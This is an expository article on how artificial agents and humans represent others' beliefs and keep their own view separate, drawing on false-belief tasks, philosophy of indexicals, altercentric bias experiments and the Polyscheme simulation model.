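# How Artificial Agents Represent Other Minds Without a Fixed Boundary Between Self and Others

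## What it means for a machine to attribute beliefs and intentions

Mindreading, or theory of mind, is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to an agent in order to explain or predict what it does. The term "theory of mind" dates from David Premack and Guy Woodruff's 1978 paper "Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?" *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an everyday example. Steve wants a banana and believes that there are none left at home but some at the local grocery store. Anyone who attributes this desire and belief to Steve can explain why he has just left the house and predict where he is heading. They can also act on the prediction, by meeting him at the store or preparing a surprise party while he is out.

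An artificial agent has some representation of the world and usually some goals of its own. If it deals with people or other machines, it must also represent what they believe and want, and keep this separate from what it takes to be true itself. Engineers can store the two kinds of content in separate parts of the system, or store everything in one format where only a label marks a belief as the system's own or someone else's. In the second design, a wrong label could lead the system to treat someone else's belief as its own.

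### Belief, desire and intention

Philosophers use "believe" to mean regarding something as true. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, give simple examples, such as the belief that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. Believing something doesn't require reflecting on it. People believe that they have heads, to use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief, but they hardly ever think about it. The word can be applied to machines because belief in this sense doesn't require a conscious episode.

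According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if the world is the way the believer takes it to be, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be the way the agent wants it. If Steve's belief about the grocery store doesn't match the store, he has made a mistake. When he wants a banana and his kitchen is empty, he goes shopping for one, but he hasn't made a mistake.

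An intention is what an agent has settled on doing. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a separate kind of mental state. Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* describes two common approaches. One is the desire-belief model, on which a person's intention to go to the store reduces to certain of their desires and beliefs. The disagreement matters in practice because anyone designing a mindreading machine must either store intentions separately or compute them from beliefs and desires when needed.

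According to the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), a mindreader attributing beliefs and intentions must represent the attitude (believing, wanting), its content (that the store has bananas), and how attitudes interact. For example, Steve goes to the store because he wants bananas and believes the store has them.

### Sally, Anne and the marble

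The best-known test of mindreading is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In its most famous version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The person taking the test must predict where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

The right answer is the basket. Four- and five-year-olds have little trouble with the task, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind*, whereas three-year-olds typically point to the box. A 1985 experiment by Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith made the task famous outside developmental psychology. In that experiment, 85% of typically developing four-year-olds and 86% of children with Down syndrome passed, but only 20% of autistic children did. General learning difficulties could not explain the gap, because the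 children with Down syndrome had lower IQs than the autistic children.

Sally's belief has to be false for the test to show whether a child is tracking what she believes. Suppose Sally had stayed and watched Anne move the marble. She would then look in the box. A child who works out what Sally believes will give that answer, but so will a child who has no idea that Sally has beliefs and just reports where the marble is. The two children will answer differently only when Sally is wrong about where the marble is.

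*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) makes this point precise using memo, a programming language for modelling agents who reason about one another. In memo, "knows" links an agent directly to the modeller's own record of a fact, and "thinks" opens a separate small model of the world as that agent takes it to be, which may contradict the modeller's record. Removing "thinks", along with a companion construct for learning from observation, leaves a reduced language the researchers call memo-junior. They try it on a task similar to the Sally story, in which a child finds that a candy box contains a pencil and has to say what a friend outside the room will expect to be in it. A memo program predicts that the friend will guess candy. The closest statement available in memo-junior is that the friend knows the contents, so the program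 predicts a pencil, which is what three-year-olds say.

Memo-junior can still represent an agent whose desires differ from the modeller's. In one experiment, small children who liked crackers themselves gave broccoli to an adult who had shown disgust at the crackers. A system may therefore represent what others want quite well and still have no means of representing that they are mistaken. Chandra and colleagues assume for the sake of the example that three-year-olds have this limitation, but some psychologists think that younger children have the concept of belief and cannot yet suppress the answer that matches reality.

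Having a false belief also differs from having none. A passer-by who has never heard of the marble does not believe it is in the basket and will not search there. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (Gurney and Marsella, 2026) includes this difference in its formal account of mindreading, which represents an agent's situation as a graph. If Sally has a false belief, the graph links her to a state of affairs that does not hold, while the passer-by has no link.

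Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. Suppose Sally saw the move through the keyhole and Anne did not notice. Sally now believes that the marble is in the box, but Anne believes that Sally believes it is in the basket. Anne's belief about Sally's belief is nested, and nesting can in principle go on forever. In memo, one "thinks" can contain another to any depth. Real reasoners have to stop somewhere, and Gurney and Marsella limit the depth to the observer's own capacity for nesting or the capacity the observer attributes to the other agent, whichever is smaller.

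Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind Your Theory* that an agent has to choose how many layers of belief to model, including whether to model another mind at all, before it infers what that mind contains. Most tests reveal how many layers are needed. When the researchers asked language models (the text-generating programs behind chatbots) how many layers of belief a test question involved, OpenAI's GPT-4o was nearly perfect on two benchmarks chosen for their hard belief questions.

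### Predicting, representing, acting

The term "mindreading" covers three abilities that are easy to confuse: predicting what an agent will do, representing the mental state behind the behaviour, and using that representation to choose one's own action.

A machine can predict behaviour without attributing beliefs or intentions. Software in a driverless car, for example, may forecast a pedestrian's path very well from patterns in earlier paths, even though nothing in its design represents the pedestrian's belief that the road is clear. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) uses trajectory prediction as an example of a method that forecasts behaviour but cannot explain the reasons for it.

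A correct answer about Sally is better evidence than a correct forecast of footsteps, but a machine could still produce it by a simple shortcut. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, illustrate this with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead shows that it recognises its reflection by touching the dot. An engineer could program a robot with a single rule, to move its arm to its forehead if a red dot appears in its sensory field, and the robot would pass without recognising anything. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish whether a machine gives the answers people give from whether it reaches them by the computation people use. They argue that much of the disagreement over language models arises because some researchers are answering the first question and others the second. A model's training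 text may contain many retellings of the Sally story, so we can infer very little about its computation from the answer "the basket".

*DialToM* (2026), a benchmark built on dialogues, uses Matthew Riemer and colleagues' distinction between literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others, and functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. *EnactToM* (2026) measured the gap between the two. Its tasks put several agents, most often three, in a shared environment where they have to coordinate, and it also asks the models directly about the agents' beliefs. On the hard tasks, seven language models averaged 45.0% on the belief questions, but none completed any task on all three attempts. This strict criterion explains only part of the gap. When single attempts were counted, Gemini-Pro scored 63.3% on beliefs and 6.7% on the tasks, and O3 scored 52.5% and 5.0%.

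Stronger models have come out since. Failure at a coordination task can also have causes unrelated to beliefs, such as bad planning, so the result does not prove that the models failed to use what they had inferred about the others. But it does mean that a model's score on belief questions is a poor guide to how it acts.

### A theory of minds, or a mind as the model

Philosophers and psychologists have two classic accounts of how people attribute beliefs and intentions. According to theory-theory, people have a body of knowledge about how minds work and apply it to particular cases, much as a scientist uses a theory to infer hidden causes from observations. This mostly tacit knowledge includes the principles that people act on their beliefs to get what they want, and that someone who has not seen an object move will believe it is still where they left it. Together, these two principles predict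 that Sally will look in the basket. Theory-theorists disagree about where the knowledge comes from. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman hold that children construct it and revise it when its predictions fail, while others, including Jerry Fodor, place it in a specialised mental module that matures in early childhood.

Simulation theory, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed in 1986, holds that most of that knowledge is unnecessary. To guess a chess opponent's next move, a player can imagine sitting on the other side of the board, decide what to play, and attribute that decision to the opponent. The player needs no general information about how people think, because their own decision-making stands in for the opponent's. In Sally's case, the observer imagines having put the marble in the basket and having seen nothing since, then decides where to look. This works only if the observer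 keeps their own knowledge of the box out of the simulation, and every machine that simulates other minds faces the same problem.

### Two families of machine design

The machine designs fall into two families. In a **single-rule design**, the machine uses one general rule of inference to attribute mental states. The rule may be simulation, where the machine runs its own reasoning on inputs adjusted to the other agent's situation. Or it may be Bayes' rule, the probability formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, which lets the machine work back from an action to the beliefs and desires that would have made it likely. The simulating machines are plainly based on simulation theory. The Bayesian ones are closer to theory-theory, since they start from a small theory of how mental states produce actions and run it in reverse.

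A **unified knowledge representation** stores facts about the world, the system itself and other agents in one language, and the same general processes handle all of them. For example, it stores "The marble is in the box" and "Sally believes the marble is in the basket" as the same kind of entry.

A single-rule design, which specifies how a system draws conclusions, is independent of a unified representation, which specifies how it stores what it knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a body of knowledge in the human mind as "inert" until some mechanism uses it, and notes that a general-purpose mechanism may well work on a specialised store. A machine can therefore combine the two designs by running one rule over a single store. It can also process a single store with dozens of special-purpose rules, or apply one rule to knowledge held in several places.

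Chandra and colleagues connected a language model to the programming language memo and tested the system on a story about Travis, who lives in San Diego and wants to visit Rachel, a student somewhere in the University of California system. Travis looks up where she studies and buys a plane ticket, and the system must infer whether he thinks she is at Irvine. The language model listed the campuses and the merits of driving, taking the train or flying to each, and wrote these into a memo program. Memo then worked backwards from the ticket to infer that he probably does not, since people rarely fly to a campus within driving distance. This inference uses Bayes' rule, with facts about California supplied by the language model and assumptions about minds built into memo.

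Putting everything in one format can let one agent's preferences change another agent's choices, as the same researchers show with another small program. Zoe wants to meet Ali at a bar but does not know which one he has gone to. A programmer working in WebPPL, a general-purpose language for probabilistic models, might write Ali's choice and Zoe's choice as two variables and add that Zoe prefers them to be equal. The program runs without an error and reports a nearly 100% chance that the two will meet. WebPPL has no way to record that Zoe controls one variable and can only guess at the other, so her wish to find Ali shifts his location in the model as well as her own. Memo rejects the equivalent program because every choice and belief in memo is labeled with the agent it belongs to.

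### What a formal definition asks for

Any design, from either family, has to fill in the same blanks. Cuzzolin sets them out in a definition that is general enough to cover them all. An observer watches an agent *a* in an environment *e*. Machine theory of mind is then the problem of learning a mapping *f* that takes the agent and the environment and returns a model *m* of that agent:

*f* : (*a*, *e*) → *m*

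The model is itself a mapping. It takes the environment and returns a collection of "insights" *o* about the agent, for instance what it intends, how it feels or what it will do next:

*m* : *e* → *o*

With Sally as the agent, *e* is the room with its basket and box, *m* is the observer's working model of Sally, and *o* might include Sally's belief that the marble is in the basket and the prediction that she will look there. In a second version of the definition, *f* takes a class of agents instead of an individual. This version suits a driverless car, which can use a model of pedestrians in general for one it has never encountered. In both versions, *f* changes as the observer gathers evidence.

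To satisfy the definition, a designer has to decide whom the system models, whether it models them as individuals or types, what it observes of the scene, what form the models take, how it learns and revises them, and which insights it delivers. Cuzzolin adds eight principles, some more contentious than the definition. One has the machine use its own thinking to simulate others until it has evidence about them, and another requires it to combine simulation with hypothesis-testing. A strict theory-theorist could accept both mappings but reject these two principles.

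The definition also appears to admit a trajectory predictor that outputs only predicted behaviour, since it counts such a prediction as an insight, although Cuzzolin means to contrast trajectory prediction with theory of mind. Because *e* is the environment as the observer perceives it, the model of Sally receives a room in which the marble is in the box and has to return "basket". Everything difficult about the case is therefore left to *m*, on which the definition imposes no structure.

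In Gurney and Marsella's account, each agent in the observer's graph has a history, an ordered record of what that agent has been exposed to, and the observer derives the agent's beliefs from it. Sally's history ends with the marble going into the basket. The source of each item also matters. If Sam reads "chocolate" on the label of a closed bag, the observer should attribute to Sam the belief that it contains chocolate. But if a friend Sam trusts has already said that the bag contains popcorn and the label is wrong, the observer should attribute the belief that it contains popcorn, even though Sam read the label last. The observer has no direct access to these histories and must reconstruct them, so a mistake about what Sally saw leads to a mistake about what she believes.

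## What separates self from others in a mind

An observer who has correctly worked out what Sally saw knows that the marble is in the box and that Sally believes it is in the basket. The observer should search the box and expect Sally to search the basket. The self-other boundary is whatever keeps the observer from confusing Sally's belief with its own. The term can mean at least four different things, and a mind may have some of them without the others.

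A mind can separate self from others by storing its own beliefs in one place and the beliefs it attributes to others in another, perhaps with different mechanisms working on each. A related idea in psychology is that mindreading has its own mechanisms. Low, Apperly and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults*, argue that people have two mindreading systems. A fast one, already present in infants, tracks what others have and haven't witnessed and depends little on general reasoning, while a slower one develops later and handles beliefs themselves.

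The boundary between self and others can also be an index, a label on each item in a single store that marks whose view it is. *Spontaneous attribution of underspecified belief of social partners facilitates processing shared information* describes human memory for other people's beliefs in roughly this way, with people keeping "belief files" on others alongside their own picture of the world and in a similar format.

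Labelling a belief as another agent's does not guarantee that it won't affect the system's own actions. A system may record that Sally thinks an object is in the basket, and her belief may still bias the system's own reach towards the basket. A boundary, in the sense of protection against this influence, can be stronger or weaker.

Finally, the boundary may be the system's concept of itself, which covers what body it has, what it can do, and what it is like. A system can learn and revise the content of this concept, as the reasoning program NARS does with its concept SELF.

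In *The roots of self-awareness*, Anderson and Perlis imagine a team of search-and-rescue robots that keep their perceptions and beliefs in one shared pool instead of separate stores. Each robot has direct access to the whole pool, so the team can locate a beacon by triangulation or immediately combine evidence from distant places. One robot, JP-B4, believes that a train is approaching fast. Another, KQ-C5, believes that it must keep still because a tiger is prowling nearby. If the pool doesn't record whose beliefs these are, JP-B4 may stand still in front of the train and KQ-C5 may run from the train and into the tiger. Indexing each entry by its holder, as in believes(KQ-C5, W) and believes(JP-B4, X), prevents this confusion. JP-B4 could then tell whose belief was whose even if it had richer information about KQ-C5 than about itself.

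But JP-B4 must also treat the entries tagged "JP-B4" as the ones to act on, and it is not obvious what makes that tag, rather than another, its own.

### The shopper with the torn sack

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes how he once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap. Eventually Perry realised that the torn sack was in his own cart, so he stopped and rearranged the sack.

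Perry's argument starts from this change in behaviour. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. That belief was true, and it was about Perry, but it can't explain why he stopped, because he already had it while he was still walking. He stopped because he formed a new belief, which he would express as "I am making a mess". The word "I" is an indexical, a word like "now" whose reference depends on who uses it and when.

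Perry then tries to replace "I" with something else, but a name doesn't work. Believing "John Perry is making a mess" would lead him to stop only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which brings the indexical back. Without that second belief, the first explains his stopping no better than "de Gaulle is making a mess" would.

No description, however detailed, can replace "I" in the shopper's belief "I am making a mess." Suppose he thinks of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi. He still has to believe that he is that philosopher. The description may also be wrong. If he has forgotten that he shaved and went to the A & P instead, his belief that the bearded philosopher in Safeway is making a mess is false, but his belief that he himself is making a mess is true, so they can't be the same belief.

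A belief about the right person is not enough either. Perry imagines seeing a messy shopper in mirrors at the ends of the aisle, without realising that it is himself. He points and correctly says, "He is making a mess." This belief is about John Perry, but it makes him push his cart faster rather than stop.

Treating "I am making a mess" as a claim that is true for some people and false for others also doesn't explain, by itself, why Perry looks in his own cart. Another shopper can believe that the claim is true for Perry and have no reason to look in their own cart.

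Perry concludes that we have to distinguish what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Well-meaning shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" will all check their own carts, although each has a belief about a different person, so the state they share predicts what they do. Anyone can believe that Perry is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in that state. Perry makes the same point about time with a professor who knows all along that a meeting starts at noon but gets up only when he comes to believe that it starts now.

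Applied to machines, the argument suggests that an agent needs at least one privileged index, a label whose entries affect its own actions in a way that entries under other labels don't. Anderson and Perlis show that the privilege has little to do with the word "I". Suppose a robot named JP-B4 is leaking oil. Its database contains "I am leaking oil" and a procedure for repairing leaking robots, which is to find the robot, grab it and tow it to the shop. JP-B4 will search for a robot called "I" and report that it can't find one. An engineer could solve the problem by adding a line to the procedure that makes the robot drive to the shop if the name is "JP-B4". "JP-B4 is leaking oil" then does for the robot what "I am making a mess" did for Perry. A label is the robot's own if it stands for the robot and if any action the robot directs at the bearer of that label is actually performed on the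 robot itself.

Perry does not dispute this. Anderson and Perlis note that he later explained that indexicals had seemed essential for expressing certain thoughts, and that some readers had wrongly taken him to mean they were necessary for having them. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) still maintains that some indexicals are essential for expressing certain thoughts.

The robot also needs to put information about itself under the right label. It can't rely on recognising itself each time, because that would already require knowing which thing it is. Anderson and Perlis instead build the labelling into the robot's wiring. The sensor for JP-B4's elbow angle can't measure any other elbow, so its readings can go straight under "JP-B4". For a camera, the designer can put the robot at the origin of its own map of space and add a rule that whatever object contains the origin is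 JP-B4.

### Ducking without an "I"

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that action requires any first-person belief. In *Action Without the First Person Perspective* (2017), they defend this view with the example of François, who is about to be shot. He believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that if François ducks under the table, François won't be shot. So François ducks. Followers of Perry will object that he must also believe "I am François". Cappelen and Dever reply that the explanation could be complete without that belief, depending on how action works.

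Cappelen and Dever's action inventory model describes one way an agent could act on third-person intentions. The agent forms many such intentions and has a stock of actions it can perform. When an intention matches an action in the stock, the agent performs it. Otherwise, the intention has no effect. "François ducks" is in François's stock and not in anyone else's, so a bystander with the same beliefs and wishes doesn't duck. Cappelen and Dever offer the model as a proof of concept, not a theory of human action. In another of their examples, a company boss is too distracted to know where he or his beer is, but his assistants monitor his brain and bring him whatever he wants.

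*The Inessential Indexical* argues, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that Perry's cases, including the supermarket one, establish only that other words can't replace indexicals such as "I" in explanations of action without changing whether the explanations are true. Ordinary names can behave like this too. A person who doesn't know that Cicero and Tully were the same Roman may think Cicero clever and Tully stupid.

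The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* collects the replies. José Luis Bermúdez objects that François could have all the listed beliefs and wishes and still not move, because he thinks he is someone else. One answer draws on Ruth Millikan, who had attacked Perry's thesis in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990). Her "active self-names" are names, in the language of thought, for a person the thinker knows how to move directly. If "François" is François's active self-name, it is doubtful that he could coherently wonder whether he is François. JP-B4's label for itself closely resembles an active self-name.

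Dilip Ninan and Stephan Torre each raise a further objection to the inventory. Ninan points out that besides "François ducks", which only François can do, there is plain ducking, which he and a bystander called Anais can both do, so the inventory doesn't explain why he ducks and she runs for help. Torre imagines that Anais has a magical power to perform "François ducks" but doesn't know it. She presumably won't use it, so knowing which actions are in her inventory isn't enough to explain what she does.

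Ninan's objection has a counterpart in engineering. Suppose the rescue robots pool their intentions as well as their beliefs. If the pool contains "JP-B4 runs" and "KQ-C5 keeps still", this causes no problem, because JP-B4's motors can't make KQ-C5 keep still. But if it contains just "run" and "keep still", each robot can carry out either intention, so the hardware no longer determines which robot does which. The designer then needs a label with a special connection to the motors. Every system that acts needs something fixed to determine which intentions it carries out, but the designer can choose whether that is a privileged label or the hardware.

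Even a system with "no fixed boundary" must therefore have something that connects its decisions to one particular body. The phrase can mean that the system has no separate stores for self and others, that it learns its concept of itself, or that how well it keeps its own view separate from other people's varies. Psychologists have tested the last possibility in people.

### Errors in two directions

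A mind can confuse self and other in two directions. An egocentric error attributes one's own knowledge or wishes to another agent, as when a three-year-old who knows that the marble is in the box says that Sally, who thinks it is in the basket, will look in the box. An altercentric error lets another agent's view distort one's own judgement or action. The same child would make an altercentric error by reaching for the basket because Sally thinks the marble is there.

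Adults seem to make mild altercentric errors. In one experiment that Low and colleagues describe, people looked at pictures of a figure facing some or all of the dots on a wall and judged how many dots they themselves could see. They were slower and made more mistakes when the figure saw a different number. In another, people moved a computer mouse to a ball whose location they knew, and their path bent towards where a bystander wrongly believed the ball to be. Psychologists dispute how to interpret such results, and some explain the interference by general processes that don't involve representing anyone's mind.

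### The ball behind the screen

The most influential evidence of this kind came from Ágnes Kovács, Ernő Téglás and Ansgar Endress in 2010. Bello (2011), in *Shared Representations of Belief and Their Effects on Action Selection*, describes the design. A participant watches a film in which a ball rolls behind a screen while a cartoon agent looks on. The ball may then leave or stay, the agent goes away, and the ball may move again in its absence. The agent comes back, the screen drops, and the participant presses a key as soon as they see the ball. There are four combinations of belief:

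| Participant expects the ball | Agent expects the ball | While the agent watches | While the agent is away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Ball ends up behind the screen | It stays there |
| No | No | Ball rolls out of view | It stays out of view |
| No | Yes | Ball ends up behind the screen | It rolls out of view |
| Yes | No | Ball rolls out of view | It returns behind the screen |

The ball turned up equally often in all four conditions, and the agent's belief was irrelevant to the task. The 24 adults nevertheless responded faster when only the agent expected the ball than when nobody did, by about half a standard deviation. Their response times did not differ reliably between trials when only the agent expected the ball and trials when only the participant did. When a pile of boxes replaced the agent throughout, only the participant's own belief affected response times. Across four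 further experiments, the agent's belief had a similar influence on how long seven-month-old infants looked at the scene.

Kovács and colleagues concluded that people automatically work out what others believe and store those beliefs in the same format as their own, where they can affect how people act. Bello's computer model reproduces the pattern found in adults by applying the same rules for action to both sets of beliefs. The claim of a shared format is the weaker part of the Kovács argument. It rests on failing to find a difference among 24 people, and beliefs kept in two separate stores could also influence the same key press.

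The adult result then faced a more basic problem. *Reconsidering Automatic Theory of Mind* (Phillips et al., 2015) reports 13 experiments, beginning with three direct replications. All three reproduced the original effect but also showed a pattern that Kovács and colleagues had not reported. When participants did not expect the ball, they were faster if the agent expected it, but when they did expect it, they tended to be slower if the agent expected it too, even though an agent's correct belief should not slow them down.

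Phillips et al. tested whether the agent's belief explained the pattern. They asked some participants to respond when the ball was absent, which should have reversed the pattern, because an agent who expected no ball should then have helped them respond. The pattern stayed the same. It also stayed the same when they put a wall between the agent and the ball so that the agent could never have seen the ball.

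The cause was an attention check described in the supplementary material. Kovács and colleagues had participants press another key when the agent left, to make sure they were watching. The agent had to leave before the ball's last move to end up with a false belief, so the timing of this key press differed between conditions. People are slower to respond when they have just made another response, so a late attention check would slow the response to the ball.

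Phillips et al. tested this by removing the attention check, and the pattern disappeared in one experiment and shrank to less than half its size in another. When they replaced the agent with a light bulb, which has no beliefs, and asked participants to press the key when it lit up at the original times, the pattern came back. When they varied the agent's beliefs independently of the timing, it disappeared again. They do not consider these results conclusive evidence that adults never track beliefs automatically, but the 2010 key-press results no longer support the claim that they do. This explanation doesn't apply to the infant results, which didn't involve key presses.

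### A ball in the sand

Reaction times can show that something interfered with a response, but not what it was. In *Testing "quarantined" metarepresentational accounts of Theory of Mind*, Samuel, Lurz and colleagues (2025) therefore measured where people searched. On what they call the quarantined view, representing someone else's belief that a ball is on the left has no influence on where a person searches for it. If people instead simulate the other's belief by briefly adopting it, it might influence their own belief.

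A participant and another person watched an experimenter bury a ping-pong ball in a trough of sand, 90 centimetres long on the inside. The experimenter then moved the ball to a second spot while the participant watched. On some trials the other person was out of the room during the move and so had a false belief about where the ball was. On others they saw the move and left afterwards. The participant then marked where the ball was.

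In the first experiment, the 34 participants placed their marks about a centimetre closer to the old spot when the other person falsely believed the ball was there. This happened only on trials where participants had just named the colour of the other person's glove, and not when they had said which hand it was on, even though the hand question was meant to strengthen the effect by making them take the other's perspective. A second experiment, with 34 new participants and no glove questions, again found a shift of about a centimetre. In a separate experiment, people were very accurate when asked where the other person thought the ball was, so confusion about the other's belief probably didn't cause the shift.

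Samuel and colleagues suspected that participants' knowledge of the true location was reducing the effect. In a third experiment, with 64 participants, they hid the trough behind a curtain and told participants that the ball had moved but not where. Participants now searched an average of 31.4 centimetres from the old spot when the other person believed the ball was still there, and 28.3 centimetres when the other person had no belief about its location. This difference was the opposite of what infection would predict, and it was not statistically reliable.

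Samuel and colleagues conclude that their results fit the quarantined view better. That is reasonable if they mean there was no large effect, but the experiment could easily have missed a one-centimetre pull like the earlier ones. People's guesses vary widely, and the margin of error on the difference ran from 1.8 centimetres towards the old spot to 8 centimetres away from it. Other sandbox studies had results similar to the third experiment's. Haskaraca and colleagues found no reliable altercentric bias in three online versions in 2023. In 2025, Speiger and colleagues found none except among people who had first done a block of trials that required them to take the other's perspective. But in a 2022 study by Lurz and colleagues, chimpanzees did search closer to where another agent wrongly believed food to be.

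Even a reliable bias would not prove that the beliefs themselves had mixed. A participant's prediction that the other person will reach to the left might compete with the participant's own plan to reach to the right. The bias would then come from interference between the predicted and planned actions, while the beliefs stayed separate.

### Infants who start from the other's view

In *Are infants altercentric?* (2020), the developmental psychologist Victoria Southgate proposes that altercentric influence is strongest at the beginning of life. She suggests that young infants preferentially encode whatever other people are attending to, and that this is easy for them because they do not yet have much of a perspective of their own to compete with it. This would help explain why infants appear to follow false beliefs in experiments that only measure where they look, while three-year-olds, who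 have their own view to suppress, fail when someone asks them about Sally.

Manea, Southgate and colleagues tested the proposal in *An initial but receding altercentric bias in preverbal infants' memory* (2023). They gave infants and an onlooking agent conflicting information about where an object was. Eight-month-olds mistakenly expected the object to be where the agent had seen it, but twelve-month-olds did not.

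If the proposal is right, conflict between perspectives should appear as a sense of self develops. Yeung, Southgate and colleagues tested this in *Emerging self-representation presents a challenge when perspectives conflict* (2022), using pupil widening as a sign of conflict in toddlers of about 18 months. Those who recognised themselves in a mirror showed more conflict when their own view differed from another person's, specifically in the condition where their own view should have been hardest to ignore. This is a correlation, and toddlers who recognise themselves may also be more advanced in other ways. The eight-month-olds' mistake is more direct evidence, because an infant who simply remembered what it had seen would not have made it.

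*Predictive learning*, a theory of early development, similarly holds that an infant learns to predict its sensations and at first can't tell its own actions from other people's. The infant therefore recognises an action it observes as if it were its own, and may carry it out. On both accounts, infants respond to others before they clearly distinguish self from other.

### Training the boundary

Sam Ereira and colleagues have studied how the adult brain labels a signal as belonging to oneself or someone else. They focused on prediction errors, the differences between what a person expects and what happens, which the brain uses to update beliefs. The brain could use the same pattern of activity for everyone's prediction errors and record separately whose they are, or it could use a different pattern for each person's.

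Ereira, Dolan and Kurth-Nelson (2018), in *Agent-specific learning signals for self–other distinction during mentalising*, tested this with 38 adults. Each watched a series of events with two possible outcomes, whose probabilities slowly drifted. Another player saw some of the same events, missed others, and sometimes received ones that the participant knew were misleading. From time to time, the participant reported either their own estimate of the probability or the other player's. The researchers arranged the events so that the two estimates were essentially unrelated.

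Recordings of the brain's magnetic fields showed that a prediction error had a different pattern depending on whether it belonged to oneself or to someone else. In this case, the signal itself marked whose error it was, without a separate tag. People whose patterns were less distinct were also worse at keeping their own estimate apart from the other person's. The patterns were less informative in an equally difficult version of the task, where participants had to imagine themselves acting on false information from a computer.

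In *Social training reconfigures prediction errors to shape Self-Other boundaries*, Ereira, Hauser and colleagues (2020) tested whether experience can change this. During training, people played with two partners, and both players could see half of the events with one partner but only one in eight with the other. A day later, 40 participants played with both partners again in a brain scanner, this time sharing a third of the events with each.

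The researchers described the way a participant's own belief changes from one event to the next with an equation:

*B*(*t*+1) = *B*(*t*) + *α* PE(self) + *δ*(0.5 − *B*(*t*)) + *λ* PE(other)

*B* is the participant's estimate of the probability, PE(self) is their own prediction error and *α* is the rate at which they learn from it. The term with *δ* represents forgetting, which moves the estimate back towards 0.5. The last term is the leak. If *λ* is zero, the partner's prediction errors don't affect the participant's own belief. If *λ* is 0.1 and a misleading event gives the partner a prediction error of 0.6, the participant's own estimate rises by 0.06, ignoring forgetting, even though they know the event is misleading.

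A model with a leak between estimates of self and other best explained how participants behaved with the partner who had shared many events, while a model without the leak was best for the other partner. This held a day later, when sharing was equal. When playing with the high-sharing partner, participants were worse at reporting their own estimates but no worse at reporting the partner's, so the interference was mainly altercentric, meaning that the partner's estimates affected how participants reported their own.

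The brain scans were consistent with this result. A computer program could distinguish participants' own prediction errors from the partner's by the pattern of brain activity when the partner was low-sharing, but not when the partner was high-sharing. Noisier data might have explained that failure, so the researchers also trained a program to read the size of participants' own prediction errors and tested it on the partner's, and vice versa. This worked only for the high-sharing partner, as expected if the two sets of patterns overlapped.

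The training also carried over to a task that involved no learning. In this task, 46 participants judged what they or a cartoon figure could see in a picture. Their performance improved when the figure had represented the low-sharing partner and worsened when it had represented the high-sharing partner.

*How the brain builds a social 'Self'*, a short account of this research, concludes that experience can teach the brain to distinguish self from other more or less sharply. The behavioural evidence is fairly good, since participants did the picture task both before and after training. The brain evidence is weaker, because the difference between partners in how well the program could tell self from other only just reached statistical significance. The scans also took place only after training, so they show that the two partners differed but not how far either had moved from its starting point.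 The training altered how well the two views were protected from each other, separately for each partner. Participants still reported both estimates with their own hands, and nothing in the experiment called their connection to those hands into question.

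## Simulating another agent by one rule of substitution and correction

A machine can also begin with no boundary between self and other. It assumes that the other agent is itself, then retracts whatever doesn't fit. Between 2006 and 2011, Paul Bello and several colleagues, including Nicholas Cassimatis and the philosopher Marcello Guarini, built a detailed version of this idea in Polyscheme, a software framework for modelling human thought. Cassimatis had first developed Polyscheme to explain how infants reason about physical objects.

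Polyscheme consists of modules that specialise in areas such as time, identity, categories and rules. Each module stores knowledge in its own way, but they exchange it as propositions in a common language. For example, Location(marble, basket, t1, R) means that the marble is in the basket at time t1 in the world R. R is the real world as Polyscheme represents it, so propositions that end in R are its own beliefs. The last slot is an index that can also name a past, hypothetical or counterfactual world. The letter E in the time slot means "always".

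Polyscheme grades the evidence for and against each proposition separately, as certain, very likely, likely, maybe or unknown. It might start with "maybe" both for and against the claim that John likes Mary, then change the grade for the supporting evidence to "certain" after finding a note in which John tells a friend about his affection for her.

### Five steps and a rule

Bello and Guarini (2010), in *Introspection and Mindreading as Mental Simulation*, describe how Polyscheme attributes beliefs to another agent:

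1. Classify the other entity as an agent.
2. Open a counterfactual world C in which Same(self, other, E, C) is true, meaning that self and other are one and the same.
3. Detect differences between self and other.
4. Override the system's own facts wherever there is a difference, so that they match the other's.
5. Reason as usual inside C and predict what the other will do.

The override in step 4 uses one general rule:

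Same(self, other, E, w) ∧ Holds(P, self, t, w) ∧ ¬Holds(P, other, t, w) → ¬Holds(P, self, t, w)

Under this rule, if a property P holds of the system but not of the other agent, then P does not hold of the system in any world w where the two are the same. Without the rule, Sally would acquire everything that is true of the observer, including having watched Anne move the marble, because identical things share all their properties. Bello and Guarini note that the rule in the actual program is somewhat more complicated.

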